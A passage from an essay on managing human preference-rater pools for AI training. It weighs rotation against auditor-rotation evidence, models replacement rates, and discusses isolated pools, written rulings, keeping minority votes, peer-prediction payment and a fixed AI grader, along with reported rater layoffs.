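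Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later in the relationship. In the first year, new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal and charged 16% less, but they later raised their fees by more than the discount. The paper concludes that the Italian evidence doesn't support compulsory rotation.

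Rotation did seem to make auditors look at different things in a later European study. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, examined 6,103 annual audits in 29 countries. Auditors there must publish "key audit matters", the issues they considered most significant. On average, 19% of these topics were new in years without a change, 22% after a change of partner and 37% after a change of firm. The increase lasted only for the year of the change.

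One explanation is that audit firms standardise their methods and replace their teams gradually, so a new partner inherits much of the old approach. A few new raters who join a pool that keeps its trainer and chat channel are in a similar position. Hiring a separate vendor is closer to changing the firm. But a new topic isn't necessarily better, and Federsel's figures don't show whether the new auditors caught more mistakes.

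*Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* reports a contrasting result. After Italy required partners to rotate as well as firms, earnings quality improved, and the improvement seemed to come from changing the partner. The two results may be compatible, because auditors can change what they examine without examining it better. The Italian paper also does not show whether new partners would have helped if firms hadn't been rotating too.

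The newest evidence favours long auditor relationships. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida, who found less manipulation of reported profits after the EU's 2014 audit reform. The reform made rotation of audit firms compulsory, yet longer relationships with an auditor were also associated with less manipulation. Companies with honest accounts may keep their auditors longer, which would explain some of that association.

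Rotation should do less harm with raters than with auditors. An auditor has to learn one company's business in detail, which can take years, while Attali's trainees learned a scoring standard in half an hour. The threat to independence also differs, since auditors may go easy on the company that pays them, whereas raters in a pool mostly influence each other. Federsel notes the argument that auditors with limited tenure have less reason to learn about a client, because they have less time to profit from what they learn. Similarly, a rater who knows she'll leave in three months may not study a long guideline very carefully.

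### What happens to the raters?

If a developer replaces 10% of a 40-person pool every month, 48 people lose their places each year. Many of them will have little financial security. Katya, the former content marketer in 凤凰网's feature, had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat when her first Mercor project ended without warning.

Other cuts have been much larger. Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay. In April 2026, the outsourcing company Sama announced redundancies in Kenya after losing work from Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

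Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, calls one of those workers Grace. She had been working from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. on data for Meta's AI systems. She linked the loss of the contract to a Swedish newspaper's exposé of Meta's smart glasses, and said Meta emptied the workers' queues around midnight on the day it appeared. By November, Sama was closing altogether and blaming lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

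Nobody reports that Mercor or Meta made these cuts to improve labels, so they weren't rotation, and they were also a poor substitute for it. Mercor rehired the same people, who could have brought back any habits they shared. When Sama's workers lost the Meta contract, Meta lost their useful knowledge along with any bad habits, and it may have had no period of overlap in which to compare them with their successors.

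Sama once had something closer to a tenure limit. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, recalls that the company, then called Samasource, said it wanted workers to move on within two years. It presented this alongside claims about rising incomes, so it probably wanted to help workers get better jobs rather than give clients fresher judgements.

Planned rotation could be much kinder than these layoffs. A developer can give raters an end date when they sign, or move them to another project so that they keep earning, although they may take old habits with them. It should also pay for training. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, includes unpaid training time and loss of access to work among the problems it covers. Two unpaid days of training are a much more serious loss before a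 six-week placement than before a year's work.

Rotation could even strengthen a convention if it is explained badly. If raters believe that the people who disagree most will be rotated out first, they have another reason to match their colleagues.

### How fast should a pool rotate?

A simple formula shows how the gain from weaker conventions compares with the loss of experience. Suppose three raters score each item and the developer averages their scores. Their individual mistakes partly cancel, but a shared convention doesn't, so the average squared error is

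$$\text{error} = \text{convention}^2 + \frac{\text{noise}}{3}$$

In the earlier model, a convention's final strength is inversely proportional to the replacement rate $r$. If drift adds 0.02 a month and newcomers absorb half of the existing convention, the strength is $0.04/r$. Let the noise be $0.5 + 0.5r$, which means that in her first month a newcomer's individual judgements have twice the variance of a veteran's, and after that they have the same variance.

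| Replaced each month | Error from convention | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real pool. The error is lowest at a rate of about 27%, but it hardly changes between 20% and 30%. A developer with 40 raters would replace about three more people every month at 27% than at 20%, and would reduce the error by less than 0.01.

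If specialists are costly to train, the best rate is lower. Let $k$ be the cost of replacing the whole pool once, measured in the same units as the error. Adding $kr$ to the formula gives a best rate of

$$r = \left(\frac{0.0032}{1/6 + k}\right)^{1/3}$$

The best replacement rate is the same 27% when replacement costs nothing, 17% when $k$ is 0.5, and 14% when $k$ is 1. Because of the cube root, the rate falls slowly as costs rise, so even an expensive panel should replace some people if it has a serious convention. If there is no convention, replacement only adds noise and cost.

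With ten raters per item instead of three and no replacement cost, the best rate rises to 40%, because a larger group averages out the newcomers' mistakes but not the shared habit.

All these rates are for a convention that has reached its final strength. On a six-week project the convention would still be weak, so the best rate would be lower.

The main argument for trying something other than rotation is that a developer may do better by slowing the drift itself. If drift fell by half, the best replacement rate, ignoring replacement costs, would be 17% and the error would be about 0.21, which is lower than at any replacement rate in the table.

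### Keeping raters apart

Conventions often spread through contact, so a developer could divide its raters into pools that never confer. Each pool would need its own chat channel, trainer and adjudicator. In the earlier example of ten raters with one shared convention, the average score had a 0.80 correlation with quality. If two pools of five developed unrelated conventions of the same strength, the correlation would be 0.88. The developer could also look for conventions in the items where the two pools disagree.

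The main weakness is that separate pools may develop the same habits. Guilbeault and colleagues found in 2021 that large online groups invented similar categories without contact with each other. Two pools could also learn the same preference from shared training examples. No published study seems to have compared isolated preference pools to see how often this happens.

Collecting independent judgements before any discussion is cheaper than rotating raters, and it protects them from a domineering colleague in a consensus meeting. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes several ways to settle disagreements, including discussing each one in full and having a tie-breaker decide independently. A developer can keep the original answers whichever method it uses. If two of three raters first choose prose and all three choose bullets after a meeting,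 the training data can still record a 2–1 vote for prose.

But this protects only the items that raters haven't discussed yet. A rater who loses an argument about bullet points on Monday may favor them on her own on Tuesday, and her first answer will then already follow the convention.

### Putting rulings in the guideline

Written rulings address the private precedents that build up in chat channels and adjudicators' memories. If a researcher decides a 260-word answer is acceptable when the user asked for 200, the guideline can specify how much excess is allowed and whether the same tolerance applies to other limits. Newcomers then learn the rule the developer chose instead of a colleague's version of it. Rosenthal and colleagues used one group's problems to improve the other group's guidelines in this way.

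However, too many rules can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on high agreement and achieved it, but their labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks by how much they depend on personal judgement, which helps show where precedents belong. Anyone can count the words in an answer, so a rule about length makes sense. Whether a reply sounds condescending depends more on the rater's own experience, and a list of forbidden phrases would probably fail to capture it. For such cases, Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding of the concept. A developer could still record the ruling as an example, with a reason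 and a date, so that someone can remove it when it stops making sense.

### Keeping the votes that lost

Majority voting can turn a mild preference into a unanimous label. If seven of ten raters choose bullets and three choose prose, the vote records only that bullets won. If a reward model is trained only on the winners of many similar pairs, bullets are preferred in 100% of its data, and its loss keeps falling as the score gap between bullets and prose grows. If it were trained on all ten labels, the gap would level off at about 0.85, which corresponds to the 70% of raters who chose bullets.

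In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) studied how many labels a test set needs when researchers keep the disagreement among raters. They simulated raters from existing datasets on subjects such as toxic comments. In each simulation, one model matched the spread of people's answers and another was a distorted copy. They checked how many labels it took to tell the two models apart.

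For toxic comments, reducing each item to its most common answer required 2,500 labels, while comparing the full spread of answers required 1,000. Across the datasets, comparing the spread worked with 1,000 labels or fewer, but it needed more than ten raters per item instead of the usual three to five. With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items, so a developer would cover fewer subjects.

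This research is about testing models, so it doesn't establish how many labels reward model training needs. The simulation also treats a rater's answer to one item as independent of her other answers, which isn't true of someone who always picks the response with bullet points. Pandita and Homan plan to model individual raters.

Keeping dissenting labels also helps only while some annotators still disagree. Once the three people who prefer prose have left or changed their minds, all ten labels favour bullets. Some minority labels are just mistakes. Kraus and Kroll think a developer should reduce errors through better instructions and training, then keep the disagreement that reflects real differences of opinion.

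### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction is meant to remove the financial reason to copy the majority. In Prelec's version, the Bayesian truth serum, each rater gives her own answer and predicts how other raters will answer. Part of her pay depends on how accurate her prediction is. The rest depends on whether her answer is more common than the raters predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share who chose the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

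The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose raters predict that 15% of the pool will choose prose, but 30% do. Raters who chose prose score $\ln(0.30/0.15)$, or about 0.69, and those who chose bullets score $\ln(0.70/0.85)$, or about −0.19. A rater who privately prefers prose no longer has to hide that preference to be paid well.

The scheme does little about a convention that raters sincerely hold. If 90% choose bullets and everyone predicts exactly that, both answers score zero and the convention remains. Raters also have to answer an extra question about every item, and many will find the payment rule hard to understand.

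Other versions pay raters based on how often they agree on the same item minus how often they agree on different items. Raters then earn no bonus for always choosing answer A, but they can still earn one by favouring bulleted answers. If each rater picks the bulleted answer nine times in ten and the developer randomises which answer comes first, two raters agree 82% of the time on the same pair and 50% on different pairs, so they earn a bonus for the difference.

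Raters in a long-running pool would also have time to learn which uninformative answers earn them money, as the players in Gao and colleagues' repeated game did. A developer should probably test any such scheme for several weeks before relying on it, but nobody seems to have published a trial that long with preference raters.

### Recruiting different people

Recruiting a more varied pool addresses tastes that raters share when they arrive, which rotation alone can't remove. Pandita and Homan report that raters' judgements of offensive comments varied with politics. Independents agreed most with each other and with other groups, Republicans agreed least among themselves, and Democrats agreed least with the other groups. A pool drawn mainly from one group could therefore give a misleading picture of what people find offensive.

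Age or political affiliation may have much less to do with a preference for bullets. A developer would do better to ask candidates to judge a few pairs of responses that differ only in formatting, then recruit people with different preferences. But varied recruits can still converge once they share a chat channel, and a manager who dismisses the raters who agree least with the others may remove the variety within months. Pandita and Homan also leave for future work how a more varied pool changes the amount of data needed.

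### A grader that stays the same

A fixed AI grader could help a developer notice drift and compare pools that never worked together. The developer would keep one version of a model with one set of instructions, and have it judge some of the same pairs as the raters each month. If the raters agree with it on 70% of formatting pairs in January and 55% in June, either the raters or the answers have changed, because the grader hasn't. Asking the raters to judge the January pairs again would help show which.

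The grader's preferences shouldn't count as the right answer. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shared many mistakes, and a grader trained on last year's labels will have learned last year's convention. A reasonable grader may also become a poor one as chatbots develop new styles. Developers should hide the grader's answers from raters, since Schroeder and colleagues found that people often adopt a model's suggestions.

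Hiding the answers won't be enough if raters consult an AI model. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors reviewing ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs over similar use of AI. If raters use a model similar to the grader, they will agree with the grader more often, and the developer may conclude that their standard has improved even though they have stopped judging for themselves.
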